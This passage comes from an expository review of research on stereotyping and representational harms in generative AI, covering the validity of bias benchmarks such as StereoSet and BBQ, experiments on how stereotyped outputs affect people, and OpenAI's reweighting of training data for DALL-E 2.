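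Generators that take no prompts avoid the mismatch. *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models* (2025) studies how an attribute's share shifts between training and generation in such models. A fall from 30% to 25% is a shift of five percentage points, whatever the ideal share would be. StyleGAN2 and StyleSwin also work without prompts, and Teo and colleagues found that both produced less skewed images than the ones they were trained on.

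Girrbach and colleagues later found that they could predict 60–70% of the variation in gender skew across words, in both CLIP and early versions of Stable Diffusion, from how often each word appeared with pictures of men or women in the training data. This suggests that much of the skew comes from the data, but it does not rule out amplification, because a straight line would fit just as well if a model exaggerated every skew in the same proportion.

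### One measure, several harms

Even a well-designed measurement does not show which harm it has measured, because the same method can detect several. Katzman and colleagues describe five measurement methods for image taggers, and each can provide evidence of all four harms in their taxonomy. The table gives their examples for two of the harms.

| Method | Possible evidence of stereotyping | Possible evidence of erasure |
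|---|---|---|
| Searching for problem tags | The vocabulary contains "boyish" and "girly" | It contains "Bible" but not "Quran" or "Torah" |
| Comparing how often tags appear | Men get more tags about their professions | Dishes from richer countries get their own names, while others are just "food" |
| Comparing accuracy | "Doctor" is more accurate for men | Objects in pictures from poorer countries get less accurate tags |
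| Changing one feature | Matching headshots of male and female politicians get different tags | The tag "person" disappears after someone adds an assistive device |
| Inspecting the model's workings | The software relies on a truck when it wrongly tags someone "man" | It ignores wheelchair users when it tags a group "people" |

Katzman and colleagues therefore recommend using several methods and stating which harm each one is meant to reveal. This advice applies to accuracy gaps too, because they can indicate different harms. Lower accuracy for "doctor" on pictures of women suggests stereotyping, while lower accuracy for "human" on pictures of Black people is demeaning. A program that appeared to identify everyone's gender perfectly would have no accuracy gap, but Katzman and colleagues would still count this as evidence of reifying gender, because a person's gender cannot be determined from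 appearance.

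## Whether existing tests measure the harms they name

A test of stereotyping may actually measure rudeness, clumsy grammar or nothing in particular, and its score would look just as precise. Social scientists have faced this problem for decades because they also study constructs, which are concepts that nobody can observe directly, such as ideology or media bias. A measurement instrument is whatever researchers use to measure a construct, such as a dataset, a classifier or a set of instructions for annotators. The instrument is valid to the degree that it measures the construct its makers say it measures.

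Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that people who test generative AI should use a framework adapted from one that the political scientists Adcock and Collier published in 2001. Researchers start with a broad concept, which covers everything people mean by a word such as "stereotyping". They narrow it to an explicit definition, build an instrument that fits the definition, apply the instrument to a sample of outputs, and look for evidence that the resulting numbers are valid.

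### From a word to a number

Suppose a company wants to know how much its story-writing chatbot stereotypes women. It first has to decide what counts. Compliments and statistically true generalisations might or might not, and the same goes for a thousand stories in which every Sally is bad at maths. The definition also has to connect the concept to something observable. In Wallach and colleagues' own example, which concerns demeaning text, the observable things are linguistic patterns, such as equating a group with an animal or a disease. If $n_k$ is the number of times pattern $k$ occurs in an output, the amount of demeaning text in that output is

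$$D=\sum_k n_k.$$

A definition can fail by leaving something out. Wallach and colleagues imagine a list of patterns that omits slurs, or omits calling disabled people "inspirational". Summing the patterns found in a text can also mislead, because a comparison with vermin counts the same as a patronising compliment, and longer stories tend to score higher just because they have more sentences.

The company then needs people or software to find the patterns. Sociolinguists know the patterns, women may notice things that others miss, and crowdworkers (people who do small online tasks for pay) are cheaper but need more training. If the instructions are vague, each annotator will use their own definition. Bugs can also make the total wrong, for example if the software leaves one pattern out.

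A good test can still give misleading results if it is applied to too narrow a set of outputs. If a company tests only English stories about school, it learns little about the romances its model writes in Hindi.

Checking validity is the hardest step because there is no agreed set of correct scores to compare with. Wallach and colleagues list seven kinds of evidence. Some are simple, such as whether the definition looks reasonable and whether it covers the main aspects of the concept. Another is whether the scores differ from those for a different concept. If the company's stereotyping scores almost match its scores for negative sentiment, the instrument is probably measuring negative sentiment, and it would miss a story that praises Asian students for being naturally good at maths. Wallach and colleagues also count the consequences of measuring as part of validity. A company that suppresses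 whatever its instrument flags may also suppress useful replies to disabled people who want help writing about their own lives.

Two of the checks are weaker for representational harms than they sound. One compares a new instrument with instruments that researchers have already validated, but there are few of those for stereotyping, and two tests can agree because they share a flaw. The other checks whether the scores fit something already known, such as that demeaning text is a common cause of user complaints, but an insulted user may close the chatbot without complaining. Wallach and colleagues illustrate their framework with examples and do not report an experiment in which it led to better tests, so the case for it rests mostly on the failures of tests designed without it.

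### Norwegian salmon

The best-known evidence of that is *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (2021), in which Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues examined four benchmarks (datasets with a scoring rule). Two of them, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, test whether a language model assigns a higher probability to a stereotypical sentence than to an alternative. The other two, WinoBias and Winogender, test which person a model links a pronoun to when a sentence mentions, say, a doctor and a nurse.

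Some faults were conceptual, such as items that confused race, culture and nationality, or that contrasted groups or traits that were not comparable. Others were in the writing, which had typos, missing words and logical errors. Some sentence pairs differed in several ways at once, so nobody could tell which difference the model had responded to.

One StereoSet item begins with someone who really likes Norwegian salmon. The model then compares two continuations, in which an exchange student becomes the star of either the school's art shows and plays or its football team. StereoSet labels the artistic student as the stereotype and the footballer as its opposite. But liking Norwegian salmon does not make someone Norwegian, and the text doesn't give the exchange student's nationality. Even if the student were Norwegian, it is not obvious that people think of Norwegians as artistic or, as Truong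 and colleagues point out, that anyone would be harmed if they did. A model's preference between these continuations is therefore not evidence about stereotyping.

Wallach and colleagues attribute such faults to a missing step between defining a concept and measuring it. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs both gave a general definition of a stereotype, then collected sentences from crowdworkers without first making the definition more precise. Neither definition specified whether a true generalisation could be a stereotype, so workers contributing to the same dataset could judge this differently.

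### Later tests and what developers publish

The Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ), which Parrish and colleagues published in 2022, avoids some of these problems. A typical item describes two people from different groups, such as a girl and a boy, and asks which of them is bad at maths. In one version the text gives no clue, so the correct answer is that nobody can tell. In another the text gives the answer, so a model can't get full marks by always refusing to guess. Because every question has a correct answer, BBQ can measure one part of stereotyping as something close to an accuracy gap.

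That makes it easier to score but also narrower. In *Bias in Language Models*, Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2025) object that people rarely ask a chatbot to guess whether an unnamed girl or boy is better at maths. They also note that Google and Anthropic have described a lower BBQ bias score as an improvement on their earlier models. OpenAI and Anthropic still published BBQ results with new models in 2025.

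Developers have generally reported less detail about bias and representational harm over time. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) read developers' release documents for 186 models and scored what each contained about seven kinds of social impact. A score of 0 meant no evaluation, 1 a vague mention, 2 a concrete result with little about the method, and 3 enough detail to interpret the result. Weighting their quarterly figures by the number of models gives an average for bias and representational harm of 0.94 in 2022, 0.87 in 2023, 0.58 in 2024 and 0.57 in the first three quarters of 2025. The average for the third quarter of 2025 was higher, at 1.09, but it covered only 11 models.

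The averages partly reflect which developers released models in a given year, but some developers did report less over time. Meta reported on bias in detail for its OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2 models but only vaguely for its most recent release in the survey. Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people at organisations that develop models. One said that bias gets reasonable consideration but that, in the current political climate, "it's something we downplay". Another thought companies paid more attention to toxic content because it is a more familiar threat to their reputation.

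Outside evaluators scored an average of 2.64 across all seven kinds of impact, compared with 0.77 for developers. Part of the gap arises because the researchers found outside sources by searching for evaluations, but included developers' documents in the average even if they contained none. The scores also measure how fully someone described a test, not how good the test was, so a detailed account of a model's results on the salmon item could earn a 3.

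### Do short tests predict longer writing?

Researchers can check a short test by seeing whether models that do well on it also do well at the tasks people use them for. Lum and colleagues tried this for gender and occupation. Their short test gave a model an unfinished sentence such as "accountant is" and added up the probabilities the model assigned to male next words, such as "his", and to female ones. The test covered 40 occupations, half mostly male and half mostly female.

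The researchers also had models write bedtime stories about a child who grows up to have one of these jobs, profiles of imaginary customers for product designers, and simple paragraphs for people learning English. Most of the models wrote 30 texts for each job and task. The researchers classed each text as male or female by its pronouns and dropped any text without gendered pronouns.

They scored both kinds of test in three ways. Let $m_o$ and $f_o$ be the male and female shares for occupation $o$, and let $s_o$ and $a_o$ be the shares that follow and defy the stereotype for that job. With $O$ occupations,

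$$\text{neutrality}=\frac1O\sum_o|m_o-f_o|,\qquad \text{skew}=\frac1O\sum_o(m_o-f_o),\qquad \text{stereotype}=\frac1O\sum_o(s_o-a_o).$$

These formulas can rank the same models in opposite orders. Suppose one model portrays 90% of nurses as women and 90% of engineers as men. It scores 0.8 for neutrality (a higher score means a less neutral model), 0 for skew and 0.8 for stereotype. A second model that portrays 70% of both nurses and engineers as men scores 0.4, 0.4 and 0. The first model looks worse on neutrality and stereotype and the second looks worse on skew, so neither can be called less biased until someone picks a formula.

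The table shows how closely the short test's ranking of the models matched the ranking from each writing task. A value of 1 means the rankings were identical, 0 means they were unrelated, and −1 means they were opposite.

| Writing task | Neutrality | Skew | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedtime stories | −0.07 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| Customer profiles | −0.25 | 0.54 | −0.36 |
| Paragraphs for English learners | 0.18 | −0.39 | 0.54 |

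The average is 0.12. Someone using the short test to choose among the three sizes of Llama 2 would have picked the middle one. Only three of the nine results from the writing tasks agreed with that choice, the number expected from random guessing.

This is decent evidence against trusting the short test, but it does not prove that the test is useless. The researchers tested nine models but could get next-word probabilities for only seven, all Llama 2 or Google's Flan-PaLM models, which are now several generations old. With seven models, a rank correlation must reach about 0.79 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, so the study would probably have missed a moderate relationship. Lum and colleagues are suitably cautious in the published abstract, writing that "there may not yet be evidence" for treating standard benchmarks as reliable proxies. In the Llama 2 models, changing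 the prompt's wording also moved the short test's scores more than it moved the scores for each writing task, which is another reason to doubt the short test.

The realistic tasks did not predict each other either. The average rank correlation was 0.04 between stories and profiles, 0.06 between stories and English lessons, and 0.18 between profiles and lessons. So replacing one short test with one long one would not solve the problem. A publisher of children's books and a language school may each need their own test, and a developer whose model serves both would need many. The tasks also did not measure effects on readers. Lum and colleagues want tests based on both realistic use and tangible effects, and they acknowledge that theirs mainly cover realistic use.

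### Why practitioners leave public tests unused

People who test products have run into the same difficulties. For *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms* (2025), Harvey, Sheng and colleagues interviewed 12 practitioners between June and August 2024, most of them from large technology companies or AI start-ups. The practitioners knew of many public instruments, including StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, but no more than one or two of them used any given instrument.

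Participants often found the instruments unhelpful. One examined a dataset meant to reveal gender bias in hate speech detection software and found that many of the samples merely contained gender-related words. All 12 had rejected instruments that did not fit their product. A list of stereotypes about race, for instance, may have little to do with what a workplace assistant writes. Half were uneasy about public datasets because a model may have seen the questions during training, so a good score could reflect memorization. Participants also struggled to interpret results. One described getting a number and then having to decide "when will this number become problematic?"

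In other cases the instrument might have been useful, but workplace constraints kept participants from using it. They mentioned data licences, rules against sending customers' data to outside tools, and too little time to look for existing instruments. Some said their employers gave them less reason to measure representational harms than to measure differences in quality of service.

Several also gave low priority to measuring harms they did not know how to mitigate. This is understandable when time is short, but a harm without a known fix may then go unmeasured, which makes a fix harder to find.

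Harvey and colleagues stress that their interviews cannot show how common these problems are. They sent unsolicited emails to 73 people, one of whom gave an interview. Several potential participants declined because of confidentiality agreements, and people frustrated with public tests were probably more willing to talk. The interviews are better evidence of why tests go unused than of how often this happens.

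### How much unfairness is too much?

Truong and colleagues try to make the missing definition more precise with a principle called fair equality of chances, which relies on their distinction between morally decisive and morally arbitrary factors. Let $b$ be a harm or benefit, $d$ the decisive factors, and $s$ and $s'$ any two groups that differ only in arbitrary ways. A system is fair if

$$F(b\mid s,d)=F(b\mid s',d),$$

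where $F$ is the distribution of the harm or benefit. In words, people who are alike in the ways that matter should face the same chances, whichever group they belong to.

They use it to compare three published metrics applied to stereotyping in text. One counts the words that distinguish descriptions of a marginalised group from descriptions of a dominant one. Another compares how positive the text is when the prompt names different groups. A third takes a weighted average of emotion scores that psychologists have assigned to individual words. Nobody knows how to convert between the metrics' units, so if a model improved on one metric and got worse on another, nobody could tell whether it now stereotyped less.

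All three metrics also treat any difference as unjustified. If stories about janitors are gloomier than stories about office workers, the metrics count the gap as bias. That may be right if the janitor is always miserable for no reason, but Truong and colleagues think an occupation can sometimes justify a difference in tone. Another weakness of comparing positive and negative text is that patronising praise counts as positive.

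None of the three comes with a threshold for "fair enough", which the practitioner with the unexplained number needed. Truong and colleagues argue that thresholds should depend on the use. A general chatbot that produces something offensive in 1% of its replies might be acceptable, while the same rate in a mental health service could be a reason not to release it. They suggest weighing how common and severe a harm is and whom it falls on, with advice from the people affected. This is sensible, but people would still have to argue over the number in each case.

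The principle also fits harms to a system's users better than harms that extend to other people. It works well if a chatbot gives curter answers to users who write in a particular dialect, because each user belongs to a group and receives a benefit. When a generator draws only male surgeons, the women whose standing may suffer include many who never used it, so someone has to decide whose $b$ to measure before applying the equation.

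### What a flawed test is still good for

A developer might accept all of this and still keep the old tests. If a model scores much worse on the same questions after an update, something has changed. A crude test can also catch gross failures, such as a chatbot that compares an ethnic group to vermin. One of Harvey and colleagues' participants worked somewhere that preferred a short list of cases that must never fail, as software engineers do with ordinary bugs.

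Wallach and colleagues argue that it is no longer enough for tests to "kind of work", as some people say current ones do, now that companies use generative AI in so many settings. This argument is convincing for people who choose a model based on its benchmark results, but less so for people who only want a test to warn them of possible harm.

Some arithmetic shows when the alarm works. Suppose a test consists of sentence pairs, a share $v$ of them valid, and the model prefers the stereotype in a share $\theta$ of the valid pairs. If it chooses at random in the faulty ones, the expected score is

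$$S=v\theta+\tfrac12(1-v).$$

With half the pairs faulty, a rise in $\theta$ from 60% to 80% raises the score from 55% to 65%, which is only half the change but in the right direction. This assumes that models choose at random in faulty pairs, and they may not. An update that made a model write more about football could change its answer to the salmon item, and enough items like that would move the score with no change in stereotyping.

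A worse score is therefore a good reason to stop and read the outputs. If they include plain insults, the developer can hold back the release without a validated theory of demeaning. An unchanged or better score is much weaker evidence. The model may have learned the test, or it may now answer multiple-choice questions carefully but still write the same stories. A developer can truthfully report that a model improved on BBQ, but calling the model less biased, or less biased than a competitor's, requires evidence that BBQ predicts behaviour in the uses that matter.

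The same limits would apply to a check on how rarely a model shows women as GPs. Before each release, a company could generate a few hundred pictures of GPs from the same prompts. If the share of women fell from 30% to zero, the company's engineers should find out why, whatever share they think is right. If it stayed at 30%, they would know only that the update had not changed it.

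## What exposure to stereotyped outputs does to people

Even a valid test of a model's outputs cannot show how those outputs affect the people who see them. Wang, Bai and colleagues studied those effects directly in *Measuring Machine Learning Harms from Stereotypes Requires Understanding Who Is Harmed* (2025) and distinguished two kinds of harm. Experiential harm is negative feeling that a person reports after seeing an output, such as shame or irritation. Pragmatic harm is a measurable change in someone's beliefs, attitudes or behaviour towards the depicted group. A picture of women, for example, can cause either kind of harm without the other.

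The studies used mistakes by photo-search software, not generated pictures. If someone searches the photos on their phone for "oven", the software may return a picture of a woman with no oven in it. Wang and colleagues call this a stereotype-reinforcing error. The same mistake with a picture of a man violates the stereotype, and returning a picture of a woman with no bowl in it for "bowl" is neutral.

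### Which errors people see as stereotypes

Wang and colleagues first asked 80 Americans, half of them women, which everyday objects American society associates with men or women. Twenty people judged each of 80 objects from COCO, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Only 13 objects had a gender stereotype according to most of the people judging them, including handbags and wine glasses for women and ties and trucks for men. Nobody saw a stereotype in 18 others, including the keyboard, although earlier researchers had treated software that wrongly found keyboards in pictures of men as reproducing a stereotype.

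The share of stereotyped objects depends on the collection. When another 120 people judged 600 objects from a larger collection, a majority saw stereotypes in 249 of them, or 42%, compared with 16% in COCO. Only ten people judged each of these objects, so six were enough for a majority.

Participants who agreed that something was a stereotype often gave different reasons. They connected cats with women through the phrase "cat lady", women's supposed fondness for cats, and the word "cougar". They also disagreed about who gets hurt. One participant thought that linking women with dining tables pressures women to make dinner, while another thought it makes people look down on men who cook. An engineer responding to both complaints would have to consider how pictures show men as well as women.

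### No measurable change in beliefs

To look for pragmatic harm, Wang and colleagues randomly assigned 600 people to three versions of a search page. Each page showed five correct photographs and three mistakes. In the stereotype-reinforcing version, the search was for "oven" and the mistakes were pictures of women. The second version replaced the women with men. The neutral version kept the women but changed the search to "bowl", and the five correct photographs still matched because each contained both an oven and a bowl. Half of the participants saw these pages, and the rest saw similar ones about hair dryers and toothbrushes.

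Participants then estimated whether men or women use the objects more and which sex tends to be the homemaker. They rated women's warmth and competence, reported their feelings towards women and answered questions about sexist attitudes. They also wrote tags and captions for pictures, a job that online workers often do for AI companies. The researchers had predicted an effect on beliefs, attitudes or behaviour, but found no significant effect on any of them after correcting for the number of comparisons.

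The neutral version is an excellent control, because only the search term differs. But the exposure was weak. Participants saw three errors on one page, and each photograph had a label showing whether the object was really there. They may have seen a woman marked "Not in image" under a search for ovens as a software error, not as a statement about women. With 200 people seeing each version, the experiment also had only about an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.28 standard deviations, and less after the correction, so it could easily have missed a smaller effect.

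### Hurt feelings, and whose count

Two further studies measured experiential harm. In the first, 100 people rated, from 0 to 9, how personally harmful they found various errors. In the second, 300 people used the same scale to rate feelings such as being upset, irritated, ashamed or distressed in response to errors involving 40 stereotyped objects and 20 neutral ones. The table shows how much worse participants rated stereotype-reinforcing errors than the alternatives. A negative number means they rated the alternative worse.

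| Study | Compared with | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 people | Neutral errors | 1.06 | 0.18 |
| 100 people | Stereotype-violating errors | 0.73 | −0.16 |
| 300 people | Neutral errors | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 300 people | Stereotype-violating errors | 0.25 | −0.34 |

In the smaller study, only the women's ratings showed a clear effect; both of the men's figures were within the margin of error. In the larger study, men also rated errors that reinforced a stereotype somewhat worse than neutral ones. But men objected even more to errors that violated a stereotype, while women objected more to the reinforcing errors. These opposite reactions largely cancelled out, so the average difference between reinforcing and violating errors across all participants was −0.04.

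These differences are modest on a ten-point scale, and asking people how harmful an error is may prompt them to look for harm. But such prompting cannot easily explain why the same people rated neutral errors as less harmful. The finding that stereotypes bother women more than random mistakes do is therefore fairly solid, at least for Americans recruited online.

Clothing and make-up explain most of the men's reaction. Thirteen of the 40 stereotyped objects were wearable, and nine of those, including lipstick and necklaces, were associated with women. For the other 27 objects, men rated reinforcing and violating errors about the same. For wearable objects, the published coefficients imply that men rated violating errors nearly one point worse than reinforcing ones. Women also rated them worse, but by only about 0.2 points. Wang and colleagues did not preregister this comparison, so it needs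 replication.

People's reported distress when software finds lipstick in pictures of men may stem from "precarious manhood", the idea that men feel they must keep proving their masculinity and become anxious when something threatens it, or from hostility to transgender people. If either explanation is right, Wang and colleagues argue, developers should give these complaints less weight. They do not conclude that software should avoid finding lipstick in pictures of men. A developer who simply minimised reported distress might remove pictures of men in make-up, which would erase some people.

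This is a reasonable conclusion, but it means distress scores alone are not enough to decide what to fix. Somebody has to judge which distress deserves a remedy, and they could easily discount complaints from people they disagree with. The ratings also do not show which explanation is correct. A man might object to the lipstick error because he has been bullied for seeming feminine, which would be a better reason for concern. Wang and colleagues recommend finding out why people report harm, and researchers should do this for every group's reports, including those they find sympathetic.

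### What Stable Diffusion users felt

Interviews about generated pictures can supply some of those reasons. For *I don't see myself represented here at all*, Ghosh, Lutz and Caliskan (2024) interviewed 14 users of Stable Diffusion. They showed each person two sets of 50 pictures that version 2.1 had generated from prompts matching the person's gender or nationality, such as "Person from Canada".

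A Canadian man of Asian descent found nobody he identified with in either set, and called the erasure of Canada's diversity "pretty sad". A woman from an Indigenous community in Bangladesh noticed that the pictures of a "person from Bangladesh" included no women. None of the women in the pictures of a "woman from Bangladesh" looked like members of her community, and she said, "We're small but we're there."

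An Indian man from a city accepted that most of the pictures should show rural people, because most Indians live in the countryside, but he still expected one or two to show someone like him. His objection was compatible with using the real population as the baseline.

Other participants felt demeaned. A non-binary participant described the model's pictures of non-binary people as "women-lite". Stable Diffusion shows a black square when its filter classifies a picture as too sexual to display, and 8 of the 50 pictures of a "woman from Venezuela" were black squares. After the interviewers explained this, the Venezuelan participant was "too mad to talk" for the first few minutes of the task. Some of the pictures that passed the filter also showed women with few or no clothes. The filter hid the worst pictures, but the black squares still showed her how the model tended to depict Venezuelan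 women.

The interviews cover nationality, race and non-binary gender, which Wang and colleagues' experiments did not. They also show that a pattern across 50 pictures can hurt people even when no single picture is offensive. But interviews with 14 volunteers cannot show how common such feelings are, and the interviewers may have prompted some of them by asking whether participants saw themselves in the pictures. Ghosh and colleagues also did not measure how long the feelings lasted.

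### Experiments that found changed beliefs or choices

Several experiments have found pragmatic effects. The earliest used search engines. According to Wang and colleagues, Kay and colleagues found in 2015 that the share of women in image results accounted for about 7% of people's opinion of how many women worked in an occupation. Metaxa and colleagues found a similarly small influence in 2021, and no effect on people's interest in the occupation. In *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms* (2022), Vlasceanu and Amodio used little-known jobs such as peruker (wig-maker) and lapidary (gem-cutter), and found that people who saw more stereotypical results favoured men more when choosing whom to hire.

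Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024), in *Online images amplify gender bias*, had 423 Americans look up 22 occupations each. One group uploaded pictures from Google Images, and another uploaded descriptions from Google News. A control group looked up unrelated things such as apples and guitars. Everyone then rated each occupation from −1 (female) to 1 (male).

On average, the picture group's ratings were 0.06 further from the neutral midpoint than those of either other group. This shift was small, but it was much larger for some jobs. For "model", the text group's average rating was −0.32 and the picture group's was −0.62. A stronger association is not necessarily less accurate, since some jobs are mostly female or male.

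Participants also took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly they sort words when, for example, "men" and "science" share a key. The picture group associated men with science more strongly than the control group did, and the difference was still significant three days later. Psychologists disagree about how reliable such tests are, so Guilbeault and colleagues treat this result as suggestive. The picture group also did not differ significantly from the text group on the test.

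The most direct evidence about generated pictures comes from *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, by Glickman and Sharot. They asked Stable Diffusion for headshots of a financial manager, and 85% of the results showed white men. In the United States, men of all races make up only 44.3% of financial managers. In an experiment, 100 participants repeatedly chose which of six photographed people, a man and a woman from each of three racial groups, was most likely to be a financial manager. They then saw the generated managers, three at a time for a second and a half, and made the choices again.

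Participants chose the white man 32.4% of the time before seeing the generated pictures and 38.2% afterwards. In a control group that saw abstract patterns, the figure fell from 28.4% to 27.3%. The pictures therefore raised the choice of white men by about 7 percentage points relative to the control group, with an uncertainty range of about 1 to 13 points. The effect was 0.46 standard deviations, which psychologists would usually call medium. Glickman and Sharot replicated the effect with a slightly different task. However, participants answered the same question again knowing they had just seen AI pictures of financial managers, so some may have guessed what the experimenters expected.

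*Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* (Allan, Azcona and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments on advice, with 782 participants in total. Participants looked at faces of young white men and women and chose words to describe each person's character. They judged 24 faces without advice, then 24 more with advice they believed came from an AI analysing the faces. The researchers had chosen the words used in the advice, based on earlier ratings of how masculine or feminine each one seemed.

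Participants already leaned towards masculine words for men and feminine words for women. Stereotypical advice strengthened this tendency, and counter-stereotypical advice reversed it. In the second experiment, with 191 participants, the two groups ended up 2.59 standard deviations apart, a very large difference for this kind of research.

Stereotypical advice seemed to be more persuasive than counter-stereotypical advice. In that experiment, participants' choices were 46% as biased as the stereotypical advice but only 29% as biased as the counter-stereotypical advice. This comparison probably overstates the difference. Participants already leaned towards the stereotype, so equal shifts in both directions would also have produced unequal percentages. Participants also followed counter-stereotypical advice about men less often than stereotypical advice about men, which is a clearer sign that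 they resisted counter-stereotypical advice. For women, the direction of the advice made no difference. When GPT-3.5 turned the words into short character descriptions, the two percentages rose to 51% and 45% and no longer differed significantly.

The main limitation of Allan and colleagues' study is that the advice stayed on the screen while people chose. They therefore show that people follow biased advice while it is visible, but not that people believe it once it is gone. The finding still matters when someone writes a reference or screens applicants with a chatbot open.

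People can be hard to steer away from stereotypes when they write. In *When Stereotypes GTG* (Baumler and Daumé, 2024), people wrote stories with a program that suggested text. Anti-stereotypical suggestions significantly reduced the number of stereotypical stories, but the stories overall still leaned towards the stereotype.

The lower interview rates in the hiring experiment by Alvero and colleagues probably have a different cause: unusually attractive faces raised the standard of comparison. Raters had given the generated faces an average of 5.75 out of 7 for attractiveness, against 2.99 for the real ones. Retouched photographs had no clear effect.

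### Why the results differ

Some generated pictures have also had no measurable effect, so the disagreement is not simply between search errors and generated pictures. *Biased AI Outputs Can Impact Humans’ Implicit Bias* (Sim, Brigham and colleagues, 2025) reports three studies with 1,881 people in total. Participants tried what they thought was a prototype image generator, choosing 12 occupations from a menu and seeing four pictures of each. They then took an implicit association test of whether they linked brilliance with men.

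Stereotypical pictures did not strengthen the link compared with pictures of objects such as DVDs. Pictures with an even mix of women and men made no significant difference. Pictures that consistently reversed the stereotype weakened the link, but fewer than 5% of participants in the third study preferred them. Sim and colleagues suggest that brief exposure may add little to an already strong bias.

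A simple model makes the same point about familiar stereotypes. Suppose that someone's estimate of the share of men in a job is $b$, based on $n$ remembered examples. They then see $k$ pictures in which the share of men is $g$. If each picture counts as much as a remembered example, the new estimate is

$$b'=\frac{nb+kg}{n+k}.$$

For a lapidary, $n$ might be 3 and $b$ might be 50%, so three pictures of men would raise the estimate to 75%. For a surgeon, $n$ might be 500 and $b$ might be 70%, so the same three pictures would raise it to only 70.2%, a change too small for an ordinary experiment to detect. This fits the strong results for unfamiliar jobs and the null result for women and ovens.

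Familiarity cannot be the whole explanation, because people have also heard of financial managers. The outcome measured probably also matters. Glickman and Sharot showed people pictures of financial managers and then immediately asked them who looks like one, and Guilbeault and colleagues asked about the occupations participants had just looked up. Sim and colleagues tested a more distant association, between men and brilliance. Recent pictures are more likely to influence an answer about the job they show than to influence a general view of women.

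Even so, Wang and colleagues found no effect when they asked whether men or women use ovens more, a question close to what participants had seen. Their participants had much shorter exposure than Glickman and Sharot's, and the labels showed them that the software was wrong. No experiment has varied familiarity, length of exposure and type of question together, so how much each contributes is unknown.

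Some outcomes have not been measured at all. In *The Psychosocial Impacts of Generative AI Harms*, Vassel, Shieh and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the 150,000 classroom stories from Shieh and colleagues' audit, including those about Maria, the struggling student. They argue that such stories could hurt real students, citing research on stereotype threat, the worry about being judged by a negative stereotype of one's group. In one study they describe, Asian-American women did better on a maths test after a reminder of their Asian identity and worse after a reminder of their gender. But Vassel and colleagues did not give the generated stories to students, so it is still unknown whether a girl called Maria would do worse in class after reading them. A survey of other people's opinions of Latina students would not answer that question.

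### Slow effects

A null result after one exposure is weak evidence about years of use, because an effect too small to detect after three pictures could become large after a year. In the surgeon model, someone who saw ten pictures of male surgeons a week would have seen 520 after a year, and their estimate would have risen from 70% to about 85%. People do not learn this mechanically. They may discount pictures they know are artificial, forget them, or be operated on by a woman, so the calculation shows only that such growth is possible.

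Wang and colleagues warn against using their null result to argue that stereotypical errors are harmless. They expect pragmatic effects to be diffuse and slow, and think long-term observational studies are better suited to finding them. That is plausible, but nobody has yet shown that these slower effects exist. The null result is still evidence against a large, immediate change from a few such errors.

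There are some hints that the influence of biased outputs builds up with repeated exposure. In another of Glickman and Sharot's experiments, 50 people estimated what percentage of dots on a screen were moving to the right, each time answering before they saw the estimate of an algorithm that consistently guessed too high. Their own estimates still drifted upwards over five rounds. In a related experiment with 120 people, participants thought an accurate algorithm had influenced them more than a biased one, though both had influenced them equally. If stereotypes work in the same way, asking users whether a chatbot has changed their views would miss much of the effect. The results may not apply to stereotypes, however, because moving dots carry no social meaning and people have far less prior experience of them than of women.

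Sim and colleagues found that people who used image generators more often expressed more sexism and explicit gender bias. Repeated exposure could be the cause, but people who already held sexist views might use generators more, or a third factor such as age or occupation might explain both. Separating these explanations would require following the same people over time.

Chatbots may be better suited than pictures to studying the effects of exposure, because some people talk to the same character repeatedly. *Stereotypically Yours* (2026), a study of AI companions with assigned racial identities, points out that users' own expectations shape how they interpret the characters. Researchers would therefore need to measure those expectations before the first conversation.

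Randomly giving people a more biased system for months would be hard to justify, and Allan and colleagues reject releasing biased systems into consequential settings for research. But a company that had already decided to change its image generator could release the new version to a random half of its users first and survey both halves some months later. Nobody would get worse pictures than before. The survey would have to ask about specific beliefs, such as how many surgeons are women, because users may not have noticed any influence.

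## How mitigations work and what they have done

Since at least 2022, developers have been changing how image generators depict people. Most evidence about these changes concerns what the generators produce, not what users come to believe.

A developer can intervene in four places: the training data, the trained model (through further training, called fine-tuning), the user's prompt, and the steps that generate the output. Changes to the data or the model affect every output but are expensive to redo. The prompt and the generation steps are easier to adjust, but adjusting them leaves the model's own associations unchanged.

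### A safety filter that removed women

Changing training data can create a skew as well as correct one. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes how the company used classifiers to remove violent and sexual pictures before training DALL-E 2, its 2022 image generator. To check the filters, OpenAI trained two copies of an earlier generator, one on all the data and one on the filtered data. For the prompt "a ceo", the copy trained on all the data drew more men than women, while the copy trained on the filtered data drew almost only men.

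The filters had cut the frequency of the word "woman" in captions by 14%, but "man" by only 6%. OpenAI suspected that the original collection showed women in sexualised contexts more often, and that its classifiers might also be biased.

The remedy was to make some of the remaining pictures count for more in training. In OpenAI's example, a collection is half cats and half dogs, and a filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs. Twice as many cats as dogs remain, so counting every dog twice restores the balance. With real pictures, nobody can list all the categories that a filter has thinned out. OpenAI therefore trained a classifier to guess whether a picture $x$ came from the unfiltered collection $U$ or the filtered one $F$, and gave each picture the weight

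$$w(x)=\frac{P(U\mid x)}{P(F\mid x)}.$$

A picture with an 80% chance of coming from the unfiltered collection gets a weight of 0.8 divided by 0.2, or 4. After this correction, the weighted frequencies of "man" and "woman" were within about 1% of their original values. For the prompts that had shown extra bias, the model's pictures looked much more like the unfiltered model's.

This mitigation succeeded, but its aim was narrow. OpenAI wanted to undo the skew that its filters had added. It did not try to correct the skew already in the data, so a model that drew mostly male chief executives would still have met the goal. For the next version, OpenAI also changed the filters. The *DALL·E 3 System Card* describes loosening the broad filters and adding narrower ones for material such as graphic sexualisation, partly to reduce the bias against generating women.

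### Fine-tuning and prompt rewriting

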